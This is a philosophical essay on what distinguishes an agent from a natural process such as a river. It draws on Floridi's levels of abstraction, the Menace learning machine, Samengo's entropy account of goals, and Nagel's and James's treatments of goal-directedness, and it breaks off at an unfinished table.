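# Telling an agent from a natural process: levels of description and the information needed

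## What do a river and a traveller have in common, and why is it hard to say which is an agent?

An agent is a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of a goal. Human beings are the standard example, but many accounts include other animals, and some include even bacteria. Hardly anyone today counts natural processes such as rivers, storms and falling rocks as agents. Explaining why is harder than it looks, because a river, like a traveller, ends up in a particular place and goes around obstacles on the way.

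In the simplest version of the problem, water rises from a spring on a mountain and runs to the sea, and a traveller walks from the same mountain to the same sea. If a distant observer records only that something started on the mountain, went around obstacles and ended at the sea, that description fits the water and the traveller equally well.

Most people would still say that the traveller was going to the sea and that the water merely got there. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Teleological Explanations* (2025) likewise treats a river's goal of reaching the ocean as a figure of speech, because no water formed the river out of a desire to get there. That is surely right about water. But the observer's notes don't record any wanting, so anyone who uses it to separate the two cases is relying on what they already know about water and people.

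Water can look purposeful even from close by. Gecow (2010), in *The differences between natural and artificial life. Towards a definition of life*, describes a "river paradox" in which a spring opens on a large dry continent, perhaps one shaped like a labyrinth. The water fills the dead ends it runs into until it reaches a way out. The main current then settles into the shortest path and cuts a canyon that later water follows. This resembles a search with a memory, but Gecow denies that it is one because the outcome was fixed from the start, so "there is no choice to make."

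He admits that the paradox still needs a better solution. One difficulty is that the laws of physics are the same in a region of space that contains a person and in a region that does not, as Biehl (2018) points out in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*. If a fixed outcome disqualifies the water as an agent, it may also disqualify the traveller, whose nerves and muscles obey those laws. To separate the two, "no choice" has to mean something narrower than "physics settled the result".

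### Too little detail, and too much

An observable is a feature of a system, together with the range of values it can take. A level of abstraction is the set of observables that a description takes into account. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders based a method for judging agency on this idea. The distant observer works with three observables: where the thing started, whether it went round obstacles, and where it ended. The observer has no information about its speed, depth, temperature or heartbeat.

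Coarse-graining means treating many detailed states of a system as one state in a less detailed description. Here *r* is the full physical history of the river, *t* is that of the traveller, and *g* is the coarse-graining that reduces a full history to the observer's three entries. Although *r* and *t* differ in almost every respect, *g*(*r*) = *g*(*t*). Any test that uses only the three entries must therefore classify both as agents or both as non-agents. To tell them apart, the observer needs other observables.

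Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, argues that a goal disappears altogether when the description includes everything, down to the last particle. On her account, behaviour is goal-directed when many possible starting states lead to few final ones, as when a self-driving car reaches the same car park from anywhere in the city. Entropy measures the spread of states that a description leaves open, so this narrowing is a fall in entropy. A description that specifies the state of every particle leaves exactly one state open, so the entropy is zero. Because the fundamental laws are reversible, it stays at zero for all time, and no narrowing can occur. A goal can appear only when the observer leaves something out, whether fine detail or part of the surroundings.

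How much this proves depends on Samengo's equation of goals with narrowing, which is a generous standard. Rain that falls anywhere in a river's basin leaves by one mouth, so the river would seem to have a goal as well. Her partial reply is that people ascribe purpose only where they see no evident source of the order, or where that source would be too demanding to represent. With a river, the slope of the ground is presumably evident enough. Still, three entries are too few to separate the river from the traveller, and by her argument about the complete description, a full inventory of particles contains no goals for either, so a useful description, if there is one, lies somewhere between the two.

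### What each further detail contributes

Suppose the observer also has each route, drawn as a line on a map. Both lines wind, and they may run together for long stretches because roads tend to follow valleys. Height is more useful, since a traveller can climb over a pass and a stream cannot, but it doesn't help if the traveller stays on the valley floor. Even a climb shows only that there was some source of energy other than the descent, as there is when wind carries seeds over a pass.

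If the observer also records timing, they can see pace and pauses. A traveller stops at dusk and sets off again in the morning, but a stream fed by melting snow also rises and falls with the time of day, so a daily rhythm does little to distinguish the two. A long halt at a fork where nothing blocks either branch would be better evidence of an agent, but the observer must already know something about the ground to recognise one.

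A survey of the terrain lets the observer check whether a simple rule (go down the steepest way, and fill any hollow until it overflows) reproduces every bend. For the river, it very nearly does. A mechanism is a system that can be fully described by a fixed rule from inputs or forces to outputs, with no mention of a goal. The traveller's bends don't fit this simple rule, because the traveller leaves the easiest line to reach a bridge or a village. That is evidence against one mechanism but not against all of them, since a longer rule about gradients, paths and bridges might reproduce the walk just as well.

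An observer who is convinced that the traveller has a goal may still not know which goal it is. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) gives the example of a tennis match, in which winning, winning by a certain margin, and winning within a certain number of minutes are three different goals. Similarly, someone who arrives on the beach at noon may have wanted to reach the sea, to reach the sea by noon, or to reach an inn that happens to be there.

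Looking inside the traveller and the river gives good evidence about which is an agent, but it does not settle the question. The traveller has a nervous system, and perhaps a map in a pocket, while the water has neither. Inner evidence can also reveal what behaviour hides. *A Tale of Two Animats* (2017) examines simulated creatures that evolved in a computer. They seem to a human viewer to act with intention, but some of them do not even meet the paper's conditions for being causal entities separate from their environment. Still, an inner inspection needs a criterion for which inner structures amount to having a goal. A map in a pocket does not show that its owner is following it. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* draws a strong conclusion from such difficulties, which affect behavioural evidence as well, that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

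All of these details concern what actually happened. Counterfactual information is about what a system would do, or would have done, in other conditions. A system's policy is the rule that specifies what it does in each situation, including situations that never occur. A single journey shows the policy only in the situations met along the way. Samengo makes the same point about cars. One trip across town does not show that a car drives itself. Showing that requires trips from different starting places and in different traffic.

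Suppose a landslide had turned the valley towards an inland basin. The water would still have run downhill, ending in a salt lake, but a traveller bound for the sea would have left the valley, at least on learning where it now led. Both have a policy in the thin sense that there are facts about what they would do under other conditions, so the existence of such facts does not distinguish them. They differ in what stays the same when conditions change, which is the manner of moving for the water and the destination for the traveller. *Discovering Agents* (2022) turns this difference into a test, under which a system can count as trying to influence an outcome only if it would have behaved differently had its behaviour had different effects. The water fails this test because it would have taken the valley whether or not the valley led to the sea.

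### Three ways of predicting

A description should also help predict something, and Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, distinguished three stances by how they predict. His example is a chess-playing computer. From the physical stance, one works out the next move from the state of the circuits and the laws of nature, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. From the design stance, one assumes that each part performs its function and follows the program through; the parts may be transistors, multipliers or strategy generators, and Dennett speaks here of "levels of abstraction". From the intentional stance, one ascribes goals and information to the machine and predicts the move that would be most rational given both. The physical stance works very well for a rock sliding down a slope, the example in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, and water is similar. Predicting the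 traveller's next turn from "wants to reach the sea and thinks the bridge is open" takes far less work than predicting it from physiology. Dennett called the choice of stance pragmatic and "not intrinsically right or wrong", so the intentional stance's success with the traveller does not by itself establish what the traveller is. He returned to this question in his later work on real patterns.

### A working definition of an agent

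Many definitions of an agent use words such as "action" and "goal" that need defining just as much. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde reviewed several of these definitions and extracted a common core: "a system doing something by itself according to certain goals or norms" within a specific environment. They drew three conditions for agency from it, each necessary and together sufficient.

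The individuality condition requires the system to distinguish itself from its surroundings. If an observer has to draw the boundary, that observer also needs a boundary, which requires another observer, and so on without end. A living body avoids this regress because it makes and repairs its own parts, including its outer surface. Nothing a river does determines its boundary, so one hydrologist may include the tributaries and groundwater while another includes only the water flowing between the banks.

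Interactional asymmetry requires the system to be the source of its activity. The three researchers considered defining this by energy and gave that up because of gliding birds, which let the wind do most of the work and steer with slight movements. Statistical influence does no better. Someone diving into the ocean and someone falling off a cliff move almost identically except for a split second at the start. What they settled on was modulation:

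- d*S*/d*t* = *F*<sub>Q</sub>(*S*, *E*)
- d*E*/d*t* = *G*<sub>Q</sub>(*S*, *E*)
- Δ*p* = *H*<sub>T</sub>(*S*), where *p* belongs to *Q*

Here *S* is the state of the system, *E* the state of the environment, and *Q* the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations treat system and environment alike. In the third, which holds only over some interval *T*, the system's own state changes *p*, a part of those conditions. The diver's muscles change the conditions from solid ground to free fall, and gravity then pulls the diver down. So the current may carry both a traveller who boards a raft and one who slips off the bank down to the sea, but only the first is acting.

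To illustrate the contrast, Barandiaran (2025) notes in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* that a whispered word carries about 10⁻⁹ joules of sound and can set millions of people travelling, while moving the same bodies by outside force would take between 10⁹ and 10¹⁵ joules. This gap alone isn't enough to identify an agent, since a small disturbance can also release an avalanche. Asymmetry alone doesn't clearly exclude the river either, because running water cuts its bed and so changes the conditions of its own later flow, which resembles the third equation. Barandiaran similarly accepts that tornadoes have a causal asymmetry in the damage they do, but declines to call them full agents.

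The normativity condition best distinguishes the traveller from the river. An agent regulates what it does by a norm or goal, which it can fail to meet. Barandiaran and colleagues remark that planets cannot "fail" to follow the laws of nature. Likewise, a river that dries up in a desert has not failed at anything, but a traveller who gives up in a marsh has. The norm must also be the system's own, so an onlooker's wish for the water to arrive is not enough. In the simplest living things, the norm comes from the need to stay alive, because some conditions sustain the body and others destroy it. A walk to the seaside has little to do with staying alive, and the definition covers it only because it also allows norms that a creature acquires in its psychological or cultural life. It is harder to explain what makes an acquired norm the creature's own than to explain what makes a cell's norm its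 own.

### Goals, agency and consciousness

Whether a system has a goal, whether it is an agent, and whether it is conscious are questions that people often confuse, but they can have different answers. When a cat warms her kitten, the warmth meets a norm set by the kitten's body, but the mother provides it, so Barandiaran and colleagues do not count the kitten as the agent of that interaction. The tremors of Parkinson's disease fail to qualify for a different reason, which is that the body produces them but they are not governed by any norm of its own. Samengo treats self-driving cars as plainly goal-directed, while Barandiaran will not take human-made machines as a starting point for explaining agency, since they depend on people for their design and continued existence.

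Something can be an agent without being conscious. A bacterium that swims towards food satisfies all three of the 2009 conditions, and calling it an agent on that basis implies nothing about whether it feels anything. Dennett was explicit that one can take the intentional stance towards a chess computer whatever one thinks about its consciousness. Telling the traveller from the river is a problem about goals and agency, and one can work on it without a theory of experience. But people assume that the traveller is conscious, which may be part of why they so readily call the traveller an agent. The traveller's route, timing and policy do not support that assumption.

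## How does the level of description change the verdict?

Two people who disagree about whether something is an agent may be working from different observables. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, try to prevent this by first choosing the observables and describing the system as a set of states with rules for moving between them. They then ask whether the system is interactive, autonomous and adaptable at that level of abstraction. They wanted to show that a computer program can do good or harm as an agent even if it has no mind, but the procedure does not depend on that purpose and works equally well for water and software.

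Floridi's *Artificial Agents and Their Moral Nature* (2021), which reworks the 2004 paper, cites Alan Turing's imitation game as a precedent. Turing asked, without defining intelligence, whether a machine could pass for a person when an interrogator could observe only a typed conversation. Allowing the interrogator to observe something else would have changed the test.

### Observables, states and rules

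An observable needs a stated range of values. Floridi's *Levels of Abstraction and the Turing Test* gives the example of a traffic light. For a driver, its colour can be red, amber or green. Someone building the lamp needs its wavelength, which is a positive number. Each of the driver's colours corresponds to a band of wavelengths, so the builder's level contains all the information in the driver's level and more.

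Floridi calls levels that refine each other in this way nested, and he requires them to be consistent, meaning that whatever is true of the observables at the coarser level must remain true at the finer one. If the coarse record shows the water reaching the sea, a finer record can add the hour and the channel but can't show the water ending in a lake. Two observers at different levels can therefore disagree about whether the river is an agent without disagreeing about any recorded fact.

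Leaving out observables can also make an orderly process look random. Floridi imagines watching chess while seeing only which column each piece stands in, not which row. A rook that moves along its column seems to stay still, and whether a move captures a piece seems random. An observer who can also see the rows sees ordinary chess. This matters for agency because an observer can easily mistake a change with no visible cause for the system's own initiative.

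The second step describes the system by its states and transitions. A state is the set of values that the observables have at one moment, and a transition is a change from one state to another. An external transition involves input from the surroundings or output to them, while an internal transition involves neither. This classification also depends on the level of description. If an observer records a car's speed but not its accelerator pedal or fuel, the car seems to reach sixty miles an hour through an internal transition. If the observer also records the pedal, the transition is external.

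Then come the three criteria. *Artificial Agents and Their Moral Nature* starts from a very broad sense of "agent", in which anything that produces an effect on its surroundings qualifies, and notes that at this level a person and an earthquake do not differ. The criteria are meant to separate them:

- A system is interactive if it and its environment can act on each other.
- It is autonomous if it can change state without a stimulus.
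- It is adaptable if its interactions can change the transition rules by which it changes state.

"Autonomous" has a weak sense here and does not imply free will or self-government. "Interactive" also has a weak sense, since Floridi counts the gravitational pull between two bodies as an interaction.

An observer has to judge whether something is interactive, autonomous and adaptable from the chosen observables alone. In Floridi's example, someone who watches a rock for ten seconds from ten metres away can call it non-interactive. Over a longer period, the rock erodes, absorbs heat by day and gives it off at night, so it does interact with its environment. A swinging pendulum is autonomous, but neither interactive nor adaptable, if the description omits gravity and air resistance. Floridi says it becomes adaptable when the description includes air resistance, and interactive when it includes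 the whistling of the air. He does not conclude that this makes the pendulum an agent, but if the description includes both and still omits gravity, the pendulum seems to meet all three criteria. I think this is partly a problem with his use of "adaptable", because a pendulum slowed by air follows the same law throughout.

### The matchbox machine

The main worked example in *Artificial Agents and Their Moral Nature* is Menace, a device that learns to play noughts and crosses. Donald Michie described it in 1961 and built it from matchboxes and beads. According to Chalkdust's *Menace*, it has 304 boxes, one for each board layout it can face when it always moves first, counting rotations and reflections as the same layout. Each box holds coloured beads, and each colour stands for a square. To make a move, the operator finds the box for the current layout and draws a bead at random.

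After the game, the operator changes the contents of every box that Menace used. If Menace lost, the operator removes the bead that chose the move. A draw turns that bead into two of the same colour, and a win turns it into four. Suppose a box starts with two beads for each of four possible moves, so that each move has a probability of 2/8, or 25 per cent. After one game in which Menace makes a particular move from that box, the probability of making it again is:

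- 1/7, about 14 per cent, after a loss
- 3/9, about 33 per cent, after a draw
- 5/11, about 45 per cent, after a win

Floridi writes that after enough games a losing move becomes impossible. Chalkdust is a little more cautious and calls the machine almost perfect.

The first of three observers sees a single game, with the board after each turn and the result. Menace responds to its opponent's moves, so it is interactive, and Floridi counts it as autonomous because its choices do not follow from anything on the board. But the observer cannot see from one game whether the way Menace chooses changes, and so would conclude that it is not adaptable and therefore not an agent.

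The second observer sees a long series of games. Menace loses less and less often, and ordinary statistics show that its way of choosing moves has changed. To this observer, it is adaptable as well, and therefore an agent.

The third observer also sees the boxes, the beads and the operator's instructions. What looked like a changing rule turns out to be a fixed rule applied to changing contents. If *b* is the layout of the board and *n<sub>i</sub>* is the number of beads for move *i* in the box for *b*, then:

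P(move *i*) = *n<sub>i</sub>* / (sum of all the beads in the box)

This formula stays the same from game to game because the third observer's state includes both *b* and the bead counts. The second observer's state included only *b*, so the probabilities attached to *b* changed between games. Floridi concludes that at the third observer's level, Menace is not adaptable and is no longer an agent.

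So the verdict goes from no to yes and back to no as the observer learns more, which means a fuller description is not enough on its own to settle whether something is an agent.

The third verdict is less secure than the other two. Floridi says that if a system stores its transition rules in its internal state, and the observer can see them there, adaptability may follow from interactivity and autonomy. That describes Menace with its boxes open, yet he denies that Menace is then adaptable. The difficulty is general, because anyone who knows how a system's rule changes can treat the changing part as part of the state and write a fixed rule for the whole system. If learning in the brain follows physical law, someone with a complete account of a traveller's neurons could describe the traveller by a fixed rule too.

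Distinguishing fast changes from slow ones is a reasonable way to keep both Menace and the traveller adaptable, but it could also make rivers adaptable, since they too have parts that change quickly and parts that change slowly. In Menace, the board changes within a game and the beads change only between games, so the beads could count as part of the rule even for someone who can see them.

### The river at three levels

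The first observer records only where the water started and where it ended. The river then has two states and one transition between them. It is not interactive, because no observable describes the surroundings. It is autonomous, because the description leaves out the slope and so records no stimulus for the change of state. It is not adaptable, because a single transition cannot show a change of rule. The traveller gets the same three answers.

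A second observer records the depth and speed of the water, the shape of the ground and the weather over one day. The river is now interactive, since a fallen trunk diverts the water and the water rolls pebbles along the bed. It counts as autonomous only if the weather record omits rain on the hills upstream, because the river then rises under a clear sky with no recorded external cause. The river is not adaptable on this timescale, because the bed barely changes in a day and the same inflow produces the same depth at noon and at midnight.

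Over the same day, the traveller sits down and gets up again when nothing in the terrain or the weather has changed. If they find one bridge closed, they may start asking about bridges before leaving the road, which changes the rule they use to choose a route. So at this level, the three criteria do separate the traveller from the river.

There is reason to think this result doesn't depend only on the chosen level of description. The observables that would explain the river's rise are outside the river, and a wider survey would find them. Those that would explain why the traveller gets up, such as tiredness and hunger, are mostly inside the traveller. Including more of the surroundings in the description therefore removes the river's autonomy but leaves most of the traveller's. This comparison requires a boundary between inside and outside, which for the river is a matter of convention.

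A third observer records rainfall, flow and the course of the channel over several centuries. Floods cut into the banks and silt fills old bends, so water from a storm that would once have flooded a meadow now stays within the channel. The river's own earlier flow has helped to change the relation between rain and flow. The river is adaptable by the letter of the definition, and it is plainly interactive. If the record gives only ten-year averages, it may look autonomous too, because the river can break through to a new course in a decade of ordinary average rainfall. At this level the river meets all three criteria and counts as an agent.

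As with Menace, the adaptability disappears when the observer adds more detail. If the description includes the detailed shape of the bed and the laws of erosion, the channel becomes part of the state, and a fixed rule covers both the channel and the flow. Whether cutting a channel resembles learning in any deeper sense is a separate question. The traveller, who was the clearest agent over a day, now barely appears in the record. A level that suits one system may be useless for another, so the two are hard to compare at a single level.

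Floridi denies that this makes agency a matter of taste. Observers can compare levels and rank them by how well they serve a purpose, using criteria such as informativeness, explanatory power and consistency with the data. They can therefore object to the ten-year averages, which leave out storms that would explain the new course. But the ranking depends on the purpose, and wanting to decide whether something is an agent does not by itself determine how much detail to include.

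### The user's level and the designer's level

For software, Floridi says that the right level for most users is one that hides the code, like the series of games with the boxes closed, because they cannot read the code of the programs they run. At that level, a program that learns is an agent, but a programmer who reads the code works at a different level and concludes that it is not an agent.

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, object that the designer's view shows a difference hidden from the user. They consider programs controlled by a table, which may be unmodifiable, modifiable or fully modifiable. From the designer's side, an unmodifiable table distinguishes the program from a human being. They conclude that such a program is not a moral agent and that its designer bears full responsibility for what it does. They argue that the designer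 keeps a strong moral responsibility even if the table is fully modifiable and the program meets Floridi and Sanders' conditions.

Floridi and Sanders answer the point about responsibility by separating being a source of good or harm from being responsible for it. A designer can therefore remain responsible for a program that is itself an agent. The objection is stronger when it concerns agency itself. Nobody designed the river, but a physicist who knows the laws of flow and erosion is in much the same position as a programmer who knows the code. Nobody yet understands a traveller that well. If the best-informed view always decides, the traveller may count as an agent only because neuroscience is unfinished. But if the user's view decides, a person who knows little about water may be right to call the river an agent.

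Neither result is attractive. The distinction between kinds of table is more promising, because whether a system can modify its own table doesn't depend on who can read it. Much still depends on the details. Menace's beads can be modified, but nothing that happens in a game can change the instructions for adding and removing them.

### The octopus arm

Figà-Talamanca argues in *From AI to Octopi and Back* that an octopus's arm meets all three criteria but still is not an agent. About three fifths of the animal's nervous system is in its arms. An arm senses what it touches, both by feel and chemically, and can respond without input from the brain, which makes it interactive. It keeps its reflexes for up to three hours after being cut off, which is good evidence of autonomy. The case for adaptability is the weakest of the three. It rests on patterns of movement that the octopus probably learns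 from experience and stores in the arm, but the animal keeps its memories of the objects it handles in the central brain.

Figà-Talamanca bases his argument on experiments in which an octopus grasped an object and brought it to its mouth, a movement researchers call fetching. The arm has no bones, so it has to bend at suitable points, and its own nerves determine where. If a severed arm made the same movement, with the same activity in its nerves, there would be no mouth for the object to reach, and an observer could not say whether the arm was fetching, inspecting or merely twitching. He concludes that the movement makes sense as an action only as part of what the whole animal does.

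He calls the missing property functional unity, meaning roughly that one system both generates its goals and pursues them. The arm pursues goals it does not generate, and the brain may generate goals but can't carry them out alone, so neither is an agent, although the octopus is. He applies the same reasoning to a self-driving car, whose software chooses a route to a destination somebody else has picked.

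One objection is that people also do things that make sense only as part of something larger. A sailor hauling on a rope, for example, is helping to navigate a ship. Figà-Talamanca accepts this but points out that an onlooker who knows nothing of the voyage can still see that the sailor is doing something on purpose, which the onlooker can't see in a compass. This contrast helps his argument less than it might, because onlookers could disagree about the severed arm. They might be unsure whether it is fetching or inspecting only because they have too few observables.

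Someone who accepts the method of abstraction could also say that the arm is an agent at the level of the arm, that the octopus is an agent at the level of the animal, and that the two verdicts do not conflict. Figà-Talamanca objects to such special senses of the word. If a thing meets none of the usual requirements for agency, he would rather call it something else. Part of the disagreement comes from how he reads the criteria. At first he takes them to pick out internal properties that make a system an agent regardless of how anyone interprets it, but later he describes them as criteria of outward behaviour. The later description fits the 2004 paper better, because the paper ties the criteria to "a given LoA" (level of abstraction).

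His objection still applies to the river, which does not generate a goal and then pursue it, even when it meets all three criteria over centuries. The criteria cannot detect this because none of them involves goals. Floridi left goals out deliberately. He argues that they would be easy to add, but that groups and organisations are easier to understand at a level without them. Dung, by contrast, includes goal-directedness in *Understanding Artificial Agency* as one of several dimensions on which a system can score higher or lower, along with autonomy, direct impact on the world, long-term planning and acting for reasons. This approach is probably better for comparing the traveller and the river, since they differ most in whether reaching the sea is a goal, but it requires some way to recognise a goal.

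### Counting the information that a goal destroys

Samengo's account supplies one. She identifies goal-directed behaviour with a narrowing from many starting states to few final ones. Her essay gives no worked figures, but the entropy is simple to calculate. When *N* states are equally likely, it is log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits, which is the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the actual state.

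Suppose a traveller is equally likely to set out from any of eight villages and always ends up at the same harbour. The entropy of the starting place is log<sub>2</sub> 8 = 3 bits, and the entropy of the final place is log<sub>2</sub> 1 = 0 bits. The journey therefore loses three bits, meaning that the traveller's final location doesn't reveal which village they came from. If the traveller were equally likely to finish at either of two harbours, one bit would remain and the loss would be two bits. Samengo allows for more than one end point, remarking that a footballer can aim anywhere inside the goal.

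The fundamental laws of physics, which she takes to be reversible, do not permit such a loss. Under reversible laws, two different complete states can never develop into the same complete state, or else nobody could run the process backwards. Eight possible beginnings must lead to eight different endings. If the traveller's location no longer shows the village, something else must, such as the traveller's memory, the mud on their boots or the footprints on the road. Assume for simplicity that everything apart from the location starts out the same in all eight cases:

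| What the description includes | Entropy at the start | Entropy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Location only | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Everything except location | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| Both together | 3 bits | 3 bits |

The goal appears in the first row and disappears in the third. On Samengo's account, the loss comes from the observer's choice of what to include, and the information has moved to a place the observer does not track.

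She illustrates the point with Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that controls a small door between two chambers of gas. The demon lets molecules pass only from right to left, so in time all the gas is on the left. At first each molecule could be in either chamber, which amounts to one bit of entropy per molecule, and by the end the gas has lost that entropy. An observer who draws the boundary around the gas alone could say that the gas "wants" to shrink. But the demon had to record where each molecule was. If the boundary includes the demon and its memory, the entropy stays constant and there is no goal to ascribe.

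The demon's memory eventually fills up. Erasing it requires energy, on the order of *k*<sub>B</sub>*T* per bit (Boltzmann's constant times the temperature), and gives off heat. Samengo infers that anything that repeatedly reaches its goal must take in order and get rid of disorder, which she calls metabolism in a broad sense. An animal cell takes in glucose and oxygen and gives off carbon dioxide, water and heat. The river also meets this requirement, because the sun lifts water to the hills and the river turns the energy of its descent into heat.

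The calculation also explains why Samengo thinks a single trip shows nothing. With one starting point, the initial entropy is log<sub>2</sub> 1 = 0 bits, so it cannot decrease.

Rivers also pass Samengo's test. A river with eight springs that drain to one mouth loses three bits, the same as the traveller from eight villages. If a hydrologist divides the river's basin into about a million plots (2<sup>20</sup>) on which rain is equally likely to fall, the loss is 20 bits. If this loss measured how goal-directed something is, the river would rank far above the traveller.

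The number of bits lost also depends on how the observer describes the end state. Suppose an island has eight springs, each feeding its own stream to its own stretch of coast. If the observer records only that the water ended "in the sea", the water loses three bits. If the observer records which stretch of coast it reached, it loses none, because each stretch corresponds to one spring. The water behaves the same way in both cases. A traveller who always walked to the nearest beach would give the same two results.

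Samengo accepts that even a trivial local drop in entropy is enough for an observer to ascribe a goal, so her account requires "little of the world, and a lot of the observer". Observers are still not entirely free in the goals they ascribe, because they ascribe them in order to predict. If the demon stops working at weekends, "the gas wants to shrink" gives wrong predictions on those days, and the observer needs a better model. Prediction also counts against ascribing a goal to the river. "The water wants to reach the sea" gives a wrong prediction after the landslide imagined earlier, while "the water runs downhill" is just as short and is right with or without the landslide. No equally short rule about slopes predicts what the traveller does.

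## Does getting round obstacles show that a process has a goal?

The landslide changed where the valley led. A smaller change is to put an obstacle in the way. The psychologist William James imagined doing this to iron filings near a magnet in *The Principles of Psychology* (1918, completed in 1890). The filings fly straight to the magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card for ever instead of going round the edge. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet when nothing stands between them, but if there is a wall, he climbs it or finds another way. The filings' path is fixed, so whether they reach the magnet "depends on accidents", whereas Romeo keeps the same end and changes his path to reach it.

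James also compared air bubbles with a frog. Bubbles in a pail of water rise to the surface, but under an upturned jar full of water they lodge against the glass, although moving a short way down to the rim would free them. A frog that needs air also swims straight up and hits the glass, but it then explores and gets out under the rim, which requires first moving down, away from the air.

James took the pursuit of ends by a choice of means as the mark of a mind. Some experiments he reports suggest that this claim is too strong. The physiologist Goltz found that frogs without their cerebral hemispheres would often escape from a jar as intact frogs do. A headless frog with acid on its right knee wipes it off with its right foot, and will often use its left if the right has been cut off. Pflüger and Lewes argued that a mere mechanism would keep waving the stump, just as the right trigger of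 a double-barrelled gun does not fire the left barrel. James declined to say whether they were right. Either way, an animal can switch to a new means with very little brain, so switching is weak evidence of deliberation, even if it is good evidence of a goal.

Streams also go round obstacles, so unless a stream has a goal, getting round an obstacle isn't enough to show that a process has one.

### Feedback, plasticity and persistence

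Tugby, in *Teleology*, describes how later writers tried to define goals by behaviour, without James's appeal to mind. In 1943, Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow proposed negative feedback as the mechanism of goal-directed behaviour. In a feedback system, part of the output returns as input, and the feedback is negative when that input restrains the output. For example, the warmth from a heater reaches a thermostat, which switches the heater off. A homing missile turns when its target turns. They held that such purposes belong to the machine itself. Rosenblueth and Wiener later pointed out that a weapon could pursue targets its designer never meant it to hit.

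Other writers, among them Gerd Sommerhoff and R. B. Braithwaite, concentrated on two features of the behaviour. Plasticity is reaching the same end from different starting points or by different routes. Persistence is returning to a course towards the end after a disturbance. An observer can test for both without knowing how the system works inside, by guessing at a goal, putting the system in various situations and seeing whether it still reaches that goal.

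The philosopher Ernest Nagel made these ideas more formal. Suppose a system in state *G* has parts *A*, *B* and *C*, whose states at that moment are *A<sub>x</sub>*, *B<sub>y</sub>* and *C<sub>z</sub>*. A "primary variation" is a change in one part that would take the system out of *G* if the other parts stayed as they were. The system is directed towards *G* if the other parts change in a way that keeps it in *G* or brings it back. Nagel also allowed for degrees of directedness, since one system can cope with a wider range of primary variations than another.

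His main example is the water in a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. The kidneys take water out and the muscles release water in. If *w* is the amount of water in the blood, *D* the net gain from drinking and sweating, *M* the release from the muscles and *K* the removal by the kidneys, then roughly:

d*w*/d*t* = *D* + *M*(*w*) − *K*(*w*)

A long drink raises *D*, so *w* begins to rise. The kidneys then remove more and the muscles release less, which brings *w* back down. Sweating has the opposite effect.

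### The marble in the bowl

A marble in a bowl also passes these tests. It reaches the bottom from any point on the side, and if somebody nudges it, it rolls back. A pendulum that a gust of wind disturbs returns to its lowest point. Water finds its level in the same way. If *L* is the amount of water in a lake, *I* the inflow and *O* the outflow through an outlet, then:

d*L*/d*t* = *I* − *O*(*L*)

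A storm raises *I*, the lake rises, more water leaves through the outlet, and the lake sinks back. The lake's equation has the same general form as the one for the blood. Nagel himself warned that if restoring an equilibrium is enough to make a process goal-directed, the concept applies to "well nigh all processes" and becomes superfluous.

His answer was that the variables that control a goal-directed system must be independent, meaning that at a given moment any value of one is compatible with any value of the others. His example is the governor on a steam engine, a pair of spinning arms that spread as the engine speeds up and so reduce the supply of steam. If an engineer disconnects the governor, no law of nature links the spread of its arms to the speed of the engine. In a pendulum, by contrast, the bob's displacement fixes the force that pulls it back by natural law, and nobody can disconnect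 the two. When a bob of mass *m* hangs at an angle *θ*, the force along its arc is *mg* sin *θ*, where *g* is the strength of gravity.

This sounds promising, but it isn't clear which variables have to be independent. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, tries five readings and finds a problem with each:

| What must be independent | Bedau's objection |
|---|---|
| Any two variables that affect the system | A pendulum on a rubber band passes, because its length changes with the temperature |
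| Two of the forces that restore the goal state | A steel pendulum above a magnet passes, because gravity and magnetism both pull it back |
| Two restoring forces that also work in coordination | The kidneys and muscles fail, because each responds only to the blood |
| The disturbing forces and the restoring forces | Most real goal-directed systems fail, because their whole job is to balance the two |
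| The disturbing and restoring forces, setting aside any balance that the system itself brings about | The marble passes, because breaking the bowl destroys the balance |

The last reading is the closest to what Nagel wanted, but the lake satisfies it too. If a builder walls up the outlet, the lake's level no longer determines the outflow. Bedau concludes that no purely descriptive condition will work, because such conditions leave out value. The water level of its blood matters to a mammal, while nothing is good or bad for a marble. Bedau's view is close to the normativity condition of Barandiaran and colleagues and has the same drawback, which is that a behavioural test alone can no longer show whether a process has a goal.

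Requiring negative feedback is another way to exclude the marble and the pendulum, since neither has anything like a sensor. The lake is a harder case, because its level controls the outflow and the outflow controls its level. A defender of the feedback requirement could insist on a separate part that detects the level, as a float valve does. Rosenblueth and Wiener apparently saw no need for such restrictions. Tugby notes that in 1950 they counted a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel as goal-directed.

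The biologist Ernst Mayr called a process "teleomatic" if it reaches an end by natural law alone, as a rock does when it falls down a well, and "teleonomic" if a program such as the one in DNA guides it. A river is teleomatic on this view. Babcock (2023), in *Teleology and function in non-living nature*, objects that such distinctions depend on how much people happen to know. Nagel conceded that a pendulum might well have counted as goal-directed before Newton. Babcock imagines that someone discovers a law that predicts almost perfectly how microbes find food. The microbes would then seem more like falling rocks, though their behaviour would not have changed. This is a good argument against any test based on how mysterious a process seems. It is weaker against Mayr's distinction because, although it is hard to say what counts as a program, whether a stored program guides a process doesn't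 depend on what anyone knows about it.

### A hollow on the way to the sea

The frog's problem doesn't arise for the marble, because every move towards the bottom of the bowl is also a move down. We can see whether that matters by considering a path through five places with heights 5, 3, 4, 1 and 0, the last being the sea. The place at height 3 is a hollow, with the ground rising to 5 on one side and 4 on the other.

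A slow stream that follows the simple downhill rule runs from height 5 down to a hollow at height 3 and stops. It can go on to the sea only if more water fills the hollow to height 4. A traveller who knows the way climbs from the hollow to height 4 at once and goes on.

Suppose that each move takes an hour. A strong stream raises the pool by one unit an hour and a weak one raises it by a quarter of a unit. The table gives the traveller's height at each hour, and the height of the water's surface at the furthest point that the stream has reached:

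| Hour | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
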